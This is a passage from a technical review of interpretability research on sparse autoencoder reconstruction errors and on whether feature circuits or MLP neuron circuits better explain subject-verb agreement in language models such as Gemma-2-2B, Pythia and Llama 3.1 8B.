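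Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely, is in the range where errors matter most for agreement. But their figures are averages over all kinds of text. The subject's grammatical number may account for very little of the error's variance and still have a large effect on the verb.

### Rare features and curved ones

The best evidence that errors contain unlearned features comes from work on rare concepts. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, fine-tuned general SAEs on text from one subject area, such as physics. The resulting SAEs had features for more of the area's rare words than SAEs fine-tuned on general text.

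They also fine-tuned SAEs for every layer of Pythia-70M, using the same dictionary size as Marks and colleagues, to stop a classifier from relying on gender when identifying a person's profession. Replacing the general SAEs with the fine-tuned ones raised the classifier's accuracy on the worst-performing group by 12.5%. The same method would be a good test for agreement. If fine-tuning on sentences with relative clauses reduced the errors' effect on the verb, some of that effect probably came from features the general SAEs had not learned.

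Rarity can't explain why SAEs would miss number features, since singular and plural nouns are common in English text. Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues make this objection in *What is the functional role of SAE errors* when they ask why about 12 SAEs in a row would lack features for such a common task. The signal may be frequent but weak. An L0 penalty leaves weak directions in the error even when they occur often, so SAEs trained in the same way could all miss a signal that is weak in each of their layers.

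A concept can also occupy several dimensions, for example by tracing out a curve as its value changes, and an SAE then needs several features to cover it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026) proves, for an idealised encoder, that if an SAE reconstructs every activation on such a curve to within a given distance, its features capture the space containing the curve to a precision proportional to that distance. The SAE could still miss a weak signal for grammatical number, because the whole signal could fall within that distance.

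### Are the errors worse than random noise?

If errors were harmless noise, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction should do no more damage than moving it the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee (2024) tested this in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, using GPT-2 small and about two million tokens of text. Gurnee measured damage by KL divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change.

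Depending on the layer, residual-stream reconstructions changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random vectors of equal length. For attention SAEs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. The gap remained after correcting the length of the reconstruction and when changing a single token instead of all of them, so neither shrinkage nor errors that build up across tokens caused it. The effect varied a lot from token to token, with many reconstructions changing the output about as much as random vectors and many others changing it far more.

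Commenters on the post pointed out that good SAEs could produce the same result, although the word "pathological" suggests that something is wrong with the SAEs. Suppose that later layers of GPT-2 small respond to only 100 of the 768 independent directions in its residual stream. A random vector has on average 13% of its squared length in those 100 directions. An error made up of missing features could have all of its squared length in them, and it would do more damage than the random vector because the model uses those features.

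Random directions were also a poor standard of comparison. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 was much less sensitive to completely random directions than to random directions that matched the statistics of real activations. They did not test SAE errors. Lee and Heimersheim tested them later, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), after finding a flaw in the earlier baseline. Its directions ran from the original activation to a random one, so moving along them also subtracted the original activation, which by itself changes the output a great deal.

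Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two random activations with the same mean and covariance (how the coordinates vary together) as real ones. Most of the gap disappeared against this baseline. In layer 6, the reconstructions and the random changes did almost the same damage, but they differed more in some other layers. Engels and colleagues say the effect "disappears", which slightly overstates the result.

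So SAE errors do about as much damage as other realistic changes of the same size. They are therefore not harmless, but the result is equally consistent with missing features and distortion. KL divergence also covers every token in the vocabulary, so an error could produce a high KL divergence without affecting the choice between "has" and "have".

### Errors that the SAE creates

An SAE can make the error change even when the model's activation hardly does, if a feature crosses the threshold at which it switches on. For example, a feature with a threshold of 1 switches on if the activation's strength along a "plural" direction rises from 0.6 on the clean input to 1.4 on the contrasting input.

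| | Clean | Contrasting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength in the model | 0.6 | 1.4 | +0.8 |
| Feature activation | 0 | 1.4 | +1.4 |
| Error | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

If the agreement metric rises by 1 for each unit along this direction, the feature scores 1.4 and the error scores −0.6. The error node then seems to oppose the verb that fits the contrasting input, though the model contains no opposing signal.

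Li found that such jumps are common in SAEs that keep a fixed number of features per token. When switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in that layer's feature activations. The strongest inactive feature was typically very close to the cutoff, so even reducing one feature's activation by a tenth changed the active set in 19–25% of cases. On agreement sentences, changes in the error partly cancelled these jumps.

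The same effect might explain the odd error node in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, which has a negative score but two strong positive edges from earlier features. In the example, an upstream change too small to switch the feature on goes into the error, which gives a positive edge. The full change between the two inputs switches the feature on and empties the error, which gives a negative score. Gemma Scope features do jump in this way, but nobody has checked whether one does at this node.

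The error also contains information about features the dictionary already has, because the L1 penalty shrinks their activations. In the Pythia-70M SAEs, the error would contain the part of a "plural noun" feature lost to shrinkage for "girls" but not for "girl". Patching the error would therefore push the model towards the other verb form.

Some of the damage from reconstructions may also come from a mismatch between the SAE and the rest of the model. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the SAE as it was and fine-tuned the language model around it. This reduced the extra loss from the reconstructions by 30% to 55%. The SAE did not change, so part of the original damage probably arose because the model was not adapted to its output. But the fine-tuned model might also have learned to get the missing information elsewhere, so the percentages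 don't measure the mismatch alone.

### Features built up over several layers

The most detailed study of errors in an agreement circuit is the AI Safety Camp experiment on Gemma-2-2B. A layer 18 feature for plural subjects sat above the chain of strongly linked error nodes at the last token. Kutsyk and colleagues suspected that the errors contained unfinished versions of that feature.

Their idea builds on cross-layer superposition, a hypothesis from researchers at Anthropic. Ordinary superposition spreads a concept over several neurons in one layer. In cross-layer superposition, several layers each compute part of a feature and add it to the residual stream. An SAE might capture the feature only after all the parts have been added, so the partial versions would end up in the errors of earlier layers.

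Anthropic researchers trained a dictionary on many layers at once and found that most features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually in the layers around it. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive because, as they pointed out, one layer could instead produce a complete feature and the next could amplify it.

To test the idea, Kutsyk and colleagues started from the ablation that reduced faithfulness to 0.13, which removes the last token's residual-stream errors in every layer except the last two. They then restored selected features in later layers to their values in the unmodified model and measured faithfulness again.

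They left out the last two layers because the hypothesis doesn't apply where a feature should already be complete. After layer 25, the last layer, the model only converts the residual stream into a score for each token.

If the errors affected faithfulness only through the plural-subject feature in layer 18, restoring that feature should have brought faithfulness back to 1. Raising it to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the version of the experiment, required restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19. This recovered 71–83% of the faithfulness that the ablation had removed. Restoring features in layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect, so the recovery depends on which late features are restored.

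### What restoring the features can tell us

The experiment shows that much of the errors' influence on the verb passes through a small group of features in layers 18 and 19. If it had gone around them, restoring them would probably have done much less. This matches one prediction of cross-layer superposition, but at least three accounts of the errors would lead to the same result:

- The errors contain unfinished versions of the 25 features. Without them, later layers can't complete the features.
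- The errors contain a different signal about the subject's number, which the SAEs never learned. Later layers use it to compute the 25 features.
- The errors contain no information about number, but later layers need them to work normally. Without them, an MLP receives an unfamiliar input and fails to produce the features.

In all three cases, ablating the errors weakens the 25 features, and restoring the features repairs most of the damage. The restored values come from a run in which the model had already computed the subject's number, so restoring them supplies that number without showing how the model computed it.

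Researchers would have to examine the error vectors to find support for cross-layer superposition specifically. If it occurs, the errors in layers 11 to 17 should point partly in the directions of the features that appear in layer 18, and the match should get stronger with each layer. Kutsyk and colleagues hoped to trace features across layers with a shared dictionary, but they could not train one well enough.

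The intervention may also put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026), a critical survey, warns that simultaneous edits in several places can do this. The restoration experiment changes the errors in 24 layers and then fixes about 25 features at values from a different run. Full recovery would be hard under these conditions even if the hypothesis were right, so the missing 0.15–0.25 isn't strong evidence against it.

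Kutsyk and colleagues also consider whether the errors contain what is left of a redundant mechanism. During training, a model might develop a crude way to track the subject and later a better one, without losing the first. But removing a backup should do little harm while the main path still works, and removing these errors lowered faithfulness to 0.13. The errors must therefore contain or support something the main path needs, though they could also include some redundant signals.

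### Which layers matter

To locate the important errors, the team ablated the errors within a window of layers and moved that window through the model. Short windows had little effect in the first ten layers, so the team checked this result by ablating groups of features in the same way. This also did little damage in the early and middle layers, which means that the weak effect is not specific to errors.

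Errors and features differed more in windows of eight layers, where ablating the errors did considerably more damage than ablating features, even when the features had a larger total estimated effect. Interactions between layers could explain this, because each estimate covers one node at a time. Another possible reason is that ablating an error replaces a whole vector, including much that has nothing to do with grammatical number. Kutsyk and colleagues regard the comparison as weak evidence because they had no error nodes with known contents to compare against.

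They also widened the window gradually, starting from the first layer. Faithfulness declined slowly, apart from a sharper change at layer 18, and reached zero only when the window extended into the late layers. This series and a second one that started from the last layer pointed to layers 11–18 as the critical range.

This range is a little puzzling, because the subject's number reaches the last token only around layer 16. The errors at that token in layers 11–15 might instead contain information about the sentence, such as the fact that a relative clause is ending, which later layers need in order to use the subject's number.

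Zero ablation gives this idea some support. Setting errors to zero did more damage than setting them to their averages, while for features the choice made little difference. The errors therefore seem to contain something the model needs that is the same in every test sentence. It could be information about the sentence structure or simply a shortfall in the SAE's reconstruction that recurs on every sentence of this kind.

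The restoration experiment gave the opposite result. Restoring features from layer 18 onwards worked better with the errors set to zero instead of their averages, and restoring 100 features in layers 16–19 with the errors at zero raised faithfulness to 1. Kutsyk and colleagues found this counterintuitive and could not explain it. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* found that the two methods can also disagree about a single attention head in the same model, so the full recovery needs a replication before anyone relies on it.

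### Missing information or unfamiliar inputs

A commenter on *What is the functional role of SAE errors* suggested splitting the errors into the linear and nonlinear parts that Engels and colleagues had identified. If only the nonlinear part mattered for the restoration result, the explanation would be "pretty boring", because the errors would merely keep the model's inputs normal. If the linear part mattered, the errors might contain weak intermediate signals spread over several dimensions. SAE training would do little to favor learning these signals, since they would use up several features and barely improve the reconstruction.

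A team member replied that unfamiliar inputs could explain why later features fail to form, but not why patching a single error pushes the model towards the other verb. An error that only kept the input normal should not consistently favor one verb. The commenter agreed that this made the explanation much weaker, though both could be partly true.

The patching result is the best evidence that the errors carry information about number. The dictionary may still represent this information, because shrinkage and thresholds can put part of a known feature into the error. Patching also measures the effect of one error at a time, while the drop to 0.13 comes from ablating 24 of them. The errors could carry some information about number even if most of that drop came from unfamiliar inputs.

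The proposed split would be easy to try. Researchers could fit L for each layer on ordinary text, then ablate either the linear or the nonlinear part of each error while keeping the other. If ablating the linear part had a large effect, that would favor the explanation that the errors contain unlearned or unfinished features. A large effect from ablating the nonlinear part would be harder to interpret than the commenter suggests, because a weak signal for grammatical number that falls below a feature's threshold also produces nonlinear error.

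A more direct test would replace each error with one from another sentence of the same structure, whose subject has either the same number or the opposite number. If the errors only keep the inputs normal, both replacements should work about equally well. If they carry the subject's number, the same-number replacement should work much better.

### A probing result that disappeared

The team also tried to read information directly from the errors with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activation vectors. They thought the errors might contain combinations of features, such as "exactly one of these two statements is true". In theory, a transformer can compute many such combinations and store them in separate directions, which an SAE might ignore because they are weak and rarely active.

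The test sentences were statements such as "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia." Probes could detect combinations of properties, such as who was speaking and whether the statement was true, more accurately from the error than from the SAE's reconstruction. But they could also detect a single basic property more accurately from the error, which the idea had not predicted, so the result for combinations is weaker evidence for the idea than it first appeared.

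The advantage came from the team's method of training the probes, which was sensitive to vector length. The error vectors were only about half as long as the others. When the team switched to logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights, accuracy improved everywhere, and probes on the full residual stream did best.

The probes still found information in the errors, but this result removes the evidence that errors play a special role in storing combinations of features. For agreement, a well-trained probe could test whether the subject's number can be decoded from the errors in layers 11–18. Comparing it with a probe on the reconstructions would show how much of that information the features already provide.

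## Do other units of analysis avoid the error?

Researchers can also try to remove the errors without finding out what they contain. Some keep dictionaries of features but use fewer SAEs or train them on a different objective, so that less of the agreement signal ends up in the errors. Others have gone back to the model's own neurons, which need no reconstruction and so leave no error. Neuron circuits for agreement now score about as well as feature circuits of similar size, which overturns an earlier result. But this holds only for neurons inside the MLPs, and these may be harder to interpret than features.

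### Fewer SAEs and a learned mask

Each SAE that researchers insert worsens the model's performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a single residual-stream SAE usually made a model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Inserting several at once could worsen performance further.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* therefore uses only four SAEs, about ten layers apart in the residual stream. The circuits have no error nodes, so the layer after each SAE receives only the reconstruction, without whatever the SAE missed. The model's own layers run as usual between the SAEs. Information about the subject's number has to pass through four reconstructions, whereas the Gemma-2-2B circuits of Marks and colleagues have an SAE after each of 26 layers.

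The team also stopped using a threshold to select features. A threshold is applied to each feature separately, which can produce a circuit whose features don't work together. Suppose feature A passes the subject's number to three later features, each with an effect of 0.08 on the verb, so A's own effect is 0.24. With a threshold of 0.1, the circuit includes A but not the other three, so A has nothing to pass its signal to. The team suspects that integrated gradients select "orphaned" features like A.

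Their alternative is to learn a mask. Each feature at each token position gets a mask value s, and in effect the model runs with

s f + (1 − s) f̄

in place of the feature's activation f, where f̄ is its average at that position. The feature works normally when s is 1, and s = 0 amounts to mean ablation. Training adjusts all the values together so that the circuit's logit difference matches the full model's with as few features as possible, and every s ends up at 0 or 1.

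On agreement across a relative clause, the mask produced smaller and more faithful circuits than integrated gradients did. The difference was modest, whereas on one programming task the circuits from integrated gradients never recovered more than half of the model's performance. One agreement circuit had 55 features, and ablating all of them left the full model at chance. The team also ablated five random sets of 14 features from this circuit, both in the circuit alone and in the full model. The circuit and the model often lost similar amounts of performance, so there was no sign of a large backup path outside the circuit, although five sets are too few to rule one out.

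This is good evidence that features alone can carry much of the agreement signal through a large model. But the team did not compare four SAEs with a full set in the same model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from using fewer SAEs.

A learned mask also needs a stricter check than a threshold, because training can pick any combination of features that gives the right verb, including one the model doesn't normally use. The team raises this problem and relies on the ablation tests to rule it out. A commenter who reused the code later found a bug that makes the averages used for ablation noisier than they should be. Its effect on the scores is unknown.

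Using fewer SAEs also leaves more of the computation unexplained. One commenter pointed out that an SAE on the last layer alone could reproduce the model's behaviour up to its reconstruction error and give almost no insight into how the model produces it. Placing SAEs ten layers apart introduces fewer errors, but the circuit doesn't show what the attention and MLPs in those ten layers do. The team proposes training each SAE on the change in the residual stream since the previous SAE. These SAEs would still introduce errors, but only in what those ten layers added, because everything from before would bypass the SAE.

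### Dictionaries trained on outputs or computations

Ordinary SAE training rewards a close copy of the activation, even if later layers don't use all of it. Researchers can instead train an SAE to change the model's final output as little as possible when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Coordinate | Typical change | Sensitivity of the output | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
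| First | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary SAE would keep the first coordinate, while an output-trained one would keep the second. The output-trained SAE would have four times the squared error (4 instead of 1) but lose half as much of the effect (0.5 instead of 1). Training on outputs doesn't remove the error, but it should leave less of the important information in it.

An output-trained SAE could also miss the subject's number, because number is only one of many things that affect the next token in ordinary text. The reconstruction might also lead to the right output through different computations from those the original activation produces, in which case the circuit would describe something the model doesn't normally do.

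Transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues use for their attribution graphs, learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, so their error is the part of the output they fail to predict. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an SAE in a model whose MLP outputs are sums of a few known vectors. The SAE's final error was 3.8 times the transcoder's, and the transcoder learned vectors much closer to the true ones. This is an ideal case for a dictionary, and an ordinary MLP may not have this structure.

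Transcoders have another advantage for agreement because they replace only the MLPs and don't reconstruct the residual stream, where errors did the most damage in the circuits of Marks and colleagues. The remaining errors still matter, since Ameisen and colleagues found that their model's top prediction often changed when they left out the error terms.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin, 2026) also examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found many features whose weights lined up with a single MLP neuron. In late layers, such features made up more than half of all activations. They were more stable across training runs than other features and accounted for most of the transcoders' faithfulness to the original model. These results are a reason to try using the neurons themselves as the unit of analysis.

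### What counts as a neuron

In the usual sense, an MLP neuron is one of the hidden activations inside the MLP. Llama 3.1 8B, the open Meta model that Arora and colleagues mainly studied, has 14,336 of them in every layer. Each neuron has a fixed output vector wᵢ, and the MLP adds up these vectors in proportion to the neurons' activations hᵢ:

MLP output = Σᵢ hᵢ wᵢ

This looks like the equation for an SAE, but it has no error term. The sum is exact because the model itself computes it.

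Marks and colleagues instead used "neurons" to mean coordinates of the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream. Suppose one hidden neuron in an MLP detects plural subjects and has the output vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). When its activation rises by 2, all four coordinates of the MLP output rise by 1. Representing this change takes one node in a circuit of hidden neurons but four in a circuit of output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP output has 4,096 coordinates.

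Arora and colleagues suggest a further reason to prefer hidden neurons to output coordinates. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden activation separately, which encourages meaningful quantities to line up with single neurons, but it applies no such function to its output coordinates.

The comparison used the same four sentence structures as Marks and colleagues. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. This closed much of the gap with SAE features, but under integrated gradients the neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. Relevance patching, which takes its gradients from a partly linear version of the model, closed the rest of the gap. With this method, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

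| | Marks and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "neuron" | Coordinate of an attention output, MLP output or the residual stream | Hidden activation inside an MLP |
| Neurons needed | About 1,500 (Pythia-70M) or 50,000 (Gemma-2-2B) for half of the performance | About 200 (Llama 3.1 8B) for nearly all of it |
| Scoring method | Integrated gradients | Relevance patching |

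The older counts therefore show only that output and residual-stream coordinates are a poor basis for circuits, not that neurons are. The two sets of numbers come from different models, so their ratio means little. But Arora and colleagues repeated their experiment on Gemma-2-2B and again found that circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. If the same factor applied to the 50,000 nodes, about 500 would remain, roughly the number with which feature circuits reproduce most of that model's performance. This check is rough because the 50,000 nodes include attention and residual-stream coordinates and reproduce only half of the performance.

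Hidden neurons still gave the smallest circuits when the team selected nodes without matched sentence pairs, comparing each neuron's activation with zero instead. In the Gemma models, they performed similarly to SAE features. Increasing the number of features per SAE from 16,000 to 65,000 in Gemma-2-2B did not significantly change the size of the feature circuits.

### How fair is the new comparison?

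The comparison favors SAEs in one respect, because their circuits can include error nodes. In Llama 3.1 8B, an error node contains 4,096 numbers but counts as only one node, while each neuron is a single number. The neuron circuits still matched the SAE circuits. But because the errors are kept in the SAE circuits, these scores don't show how much those circuits depend on them.

Comparing neuron circuits with the original feature circuits is less fair to the feature circuits. Marks and colleagues ablate nodes in the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. Arora and colleagues define ablation only for the type of node they are testing, so a circuit of MLP neurons apparently leaves attention and the embeddings intact. Attention moves the subject's number to the verb, so the neuron circuit keeps that step without needing any nodes for it.

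This also changes what faithfulness means. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 5.0, and ablating every MLP neuron lowers it to 1.0, because attention can still carry some information from the subject's embedding. A circuit that reaches 4.8 has a faithfulness of (4.8 − 1.0) / (5.0 − 1.0) = 0.95. It accounts for 95% of what the MLPs contribute, but it doesn't explain what attention does.

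SAEs on MLP outputs also leave attention and the residual stream alone, so the comparison between neurons and MLP features is still fair. But leaving them alone probably accounts for part of the improvement over the older circuits. A circuit of MLP features would avoid residual-stream errors in the same way.

The figure of 200 neurons also comes from testing nodes, which leaves every connection between them working. When Arora and colleagues tested the edges among 1,000 high-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to get a faithfulness above 0.8. Although a person could read a list of 200 neurons, a diagram with that many edges would be too large to read.

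### Adding attention to a neuron circuit

Attention layers have no hidden neurons of this kind, so a neuron circuit that covers the whole path from subject to verb needs another type of node. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses an entire attention head. Its circuit for Pythia-1B has ten neurons at the subject in layers 1 to 12, head 7 of layer 13, and eight neurons at the last token in layers 14 and 15.

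The researchers tested the circuit on sentences such as "The key to the cabinet", where the model favored the correct verb by an average log probability difference of 3.48. Two interventions gave the main scores:

- Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages lowered the difference to 0.76, a loss of 78%.
- Replacing them with their values from the sentence with the opposite number lowered it to −2.29. A complete switch would have reached −3.48, so the circuit moved the model 83% of the way.

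These are not faithfulness scores, because the rest of the model keeps working in both tests. When the researchers applied the same interventions to the head and all roughly 115,000 neurons in the same layers and token positions, the scores rose only to 83% and 88%. The 18 selected neurons therefore have nearly as much effect as the whole group.

A head's output is a vector, so it could leave as much unexplained as an error node does. The researchers therefore trained a search method to find one direction in the head's 256-dimensional output that controls the verb's number. Intervening on that direction alone gave about 71% on both tests, compared with 67% and 68% for the whole head. The other 255 dimensions had little effect. A similar result for an error node would explain much of it. But the search used pairs of singular and plural sentences, so it could find only the signal that the researchers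 were already looking for.

The same circuit also worked on other sentence structures and on natural sentences from Wikipedia, where it scored 73% and 82%. It failed on templates with an added adverb.

The researchers do not present the circuit as the complete mechanism. They chose some of the neurons by hand, and they found that another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the subject's number. They left out the layer 0 MLP because ablating it disrupts the whole model. The circuit therefore omits parts of the computation that an SAE circuit would be meant to include.

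Neurons do make it easier to follow a circuit through training, because researchers don't have to train new SAEs for every version of the model. After 8,000 training steps, Pythia-1B needed 42 neurons at the subject to reach 50% on both tests. After 18,000 steps it needed 21, all among the original 42.

### Can people read the neurons?

Avoiding reconstruction error is of little use if nobody can tell what the neurons do. The ratings that Marks and colleagues collected don't settle whether people can interpret hidden neurons, because their "neurons" were output and residual-stream coordinates. Bricken and colleagues compared features with hidden neurons and found the features much easier to interpret, but their model had only one layer, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

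Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for agreement on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". The order of the neurons across layers made sense. Neurons at the subject and the preposition were mostly in the middle layers and responded to the number of a noun, while those at the last token were in late layers and responded to the number of a verb. One neuron in layer 17 fired on plural nouns in several languages.

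Individual neurons could be confusing, however. The neuron with the largest score, in layer 30, activated positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Automatic labels were often unhelpful. A layer 19 neuron activated negatively on plural English subjects, but its labels included the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") and "direct references to objects or concepts". The team concludes that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

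Some of this confusion may come from looking only at what makes a neuron fire. Because its output vector is fixed, a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still contribute the same thing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, though its automatic description doesn't mention John. In their work at Anthropic, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

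It also helps to treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as Cammarata does in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these halves, or "poles", have one main job in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Split this way, the layer 30 neuron is less strange, because "it" and the Russian words belong to different poles. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Stanford researcher Chris Potts regards the essay as little more than a hunch.

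*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a follow-up from Goodfire, has firmer evidence. It tests whether descriptions written by AI agents can predict the behaviour of neurons in a larger Qwen model. Using the descriptions, a second model could distinguish random text from passages on which a neuron fired, with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was ablated, simulating its strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

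The other 27% is a different kind of error. A neuron circuit reproduces its neurons' activations exactly, but a person who relies on the descriptions still misses part of what the neurons do. Feature labels can be incomplete in the same way, so a feature circuit can have this problem as well as reconstruction error. A circuit diagram shows reconstruction error as a separate node but doesn't show when a label is incomplete.

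Many neurons can matter in general even when an agreement circuit is small. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Agreement circuits can be far smaller because they only have to explain the difference between two verb forms.

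Dictionaries still have clear advantages. They can cover attention outputs and the residual stream, where individual coordinates are a poor basis for circuits. A single feature can also summarise what many neurons do. All ten subject neurons in the Pythia-1B circuit respond to plural subjects, so one "plural subject" feature in the residual stream might be easier to understand than the full list.

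In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than neurons did, though neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

To compare readability directly, researchers could repeat Marks and colleagues' ratings and include hidden neurons. Raters would see the most influential features and neurons for the same agreement sentences in the same model, along with the words each unit promotes. They could rate positive and negative activations separately, so that a neuron with one clear meaning when positive and another when negative would not be rated as a single confusing unit.

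## What does a small agreement circuit explain?

Feature circuits are more attractive than long lists of neurons because people can label the nodes and read off an algorithm. Marks and colleagues did this for agreement across a relative clause, with 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Both circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, even with their error nodes included. The labelled features clearly affect each model's choice of verb, but they leave most of its preference unexplained, and some of the labels are probably incomplete.

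### The proposed algorithm

In both models, features at the subject detect whether it is singular or plural. Some of this information goes straight to features that promote the matching verb form. Features that detect where clauses and prepositional phrases start and end help carry the rest to the end of the relative clause, where verb-form features turn it into a preference for "has" or "have". Gemma-2-2B also has features that track whether a noun phrase's main noun is singular or plural. One of them fires throughout a plural noun phrase but not on a singular phrase inside it.

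The score of 0.21 reflects how many nodes Marks and colleagues were willing to label by hand. Larger circuits found with the same method score much higher.

The algorithm combines several claims that need different tests.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The features matter | Ablate them and see whether the preference for the correct verb disappears |
| The features are enough | Ablate everything else and see whether the preference survives |
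| The algorithm covers the whole mechanism | Label the nodes that the threshold left out and see whether they do the same jobs |
| The labels are right | Change a feature and see whether the model responds as the label predicts |

### Necessary but not enough

Ablating a few nodes eliminates the model's performance even when all the reconstruction errors stay in place, which is good evidence that the features matter. But the whole circuit by itself recovers only about a fifth of that performance.

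These results are compatible because a part can be necessary and still do little alone. Suppose one feature detects the subject's number, and ten later nodes each use its signal to add 0.25 to the agreement metric, for a total of 2.5. A circuit with only the detector and two of the later nodes adds 0.5, so its faithfulness is 0.2. But ablating the detector removes the entire 2.5, because all ten nodes depend on its signal.

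The eight nodes outside the circuit could all be error nodes. Although they normally contribute 80% of the model's performance, keeping them would not preserve that performance once the detector was removed. The ablation result is therefore compatible with a large contribution from the errors.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. In four models, replacing the values of the 20 highest-ranked edges with those from a contrasting input reduced faithfulness to below 0.1. The circuits that could do the task by themselves were often much larger.

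Ablation can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each circuit with a random set of components outside the circuit, matched in size and type. They count a circuit as necessary only to the extent that ablating it does more harm than ablating the random set. Marks and colleagues instead compare features with neurons. It took hundreds or thousands of neurons to get the same effect, which makes general damage a less likely explanation, but ablating random active features would be a more direct check.

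### Two meanings of "sufficient"

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) defines a circuit as sufficient if it produces the behaviour when researchers add it to some minimal part of the model. Faithfulness is a test of sufficiency in this sense. In the agreement experiments, the minimal part includes the first third of the model, which Marks and colleagues leave intact.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses "sufficient" differently, to describe how far patching a circuit moves the verb preference towards that of the contrasting sentence. Its neuron circuit scored 83%. The researchers preferred this test to faithfulness because it is hard to define everything outside a circuit, especially when testing a single component.

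The two scores can differ greatly. In the example with ten later nodes, patching the detector alone would fully reverse the model's preference, giving a patching score of 100%. Keeping only the detector and ablating all ten later nodes would give a faithfulness of 0. So we can't determine which circuit is the better explanation by comparing the 83% for Pythia-1B with the 0.21 for the feature circuits.

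Patching also can't show that a circuit is the only route. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that other components may have the same power to change the output. It recommends testing both sufficiency and necessity as a practical step. Passing both tests would still not rule out a backup path that becomes active only after damage.

### Is the missing part more of the same?

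A faithfulness of 0.21 doesn't mean the proposed algorithm is 21% correct. The nodes below the threshold might be more plural-noun detectors and verb-form features, in which case the algorithm could be right and the list of nodes too short. They might instead do something the algorithm doesn't include, such as suppressing the attractor.

To find out without labelling everything, researchers could lower the threshold until the circuit reproduced most of the model's performance, label a random sample of the new features, and count how many fit the existing groups. If 45 out of 50 did, the share among all the new features would probably be around 80–97%. This wouldn't work for new error nodes, because there is nothing to label.

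Work on another syntactic task suggests how large the missing part can be. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2025) studied garden-path sentences, which at first suggest one structure but turn out to have another. If "The guitarist knew the song" is followed by a full stop, "the song" is the object of "knew", but if it is followed by "was", "the song" is the subject of a new clause. If "After the politician signed the bill" is followed by a comma, "the bill" is the object of "signed", but if it is followed by "was", "the bill" is the subject of the main clause.

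They found circuits for each model's choice between these continuations. For Pythia-70M they used the same SAEs as Marks and colleagues, and for Gemma-2-2B they used Gemma Scope SAEs.

| Model | Sentence type | Features | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | The guitarist knew the song | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70M | After the politician signed the bill | 65 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | The guitarist knew the song | 179 | 0.07 |
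| Gemma-2-2B | After the politician signed the bill | 182 | 0.23 |

Hanna and Mueller say they cannot claim to have labelled the full mechanism. Getting close to a faithfulness of 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and more than a thousand in Gemma-2-2B. They labelled features by hand because language models were poor at recognising syntactic ones.

They attribute the score of 3.48 to missing features that favor the garden-path reading. Their formula may also have inflated the score, because it averages per-sentence ratios, and the full model may barely prefer either continuation of an ambiguous sentence.

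These circuits contain no error nodes. Hanna and Mueller ablate a feature by setting it to zero before they reconstruct the activation, but they don't say whether they then add the reconstruction error back. If they do, the errors contribute to every circuit's score even though no circuit includes them. If they don't, the scores are for a model that runs on reconstructions. So although the 0.20 for Pythia-70M is close to the 0.21 for agreement, it may measure something quite different.

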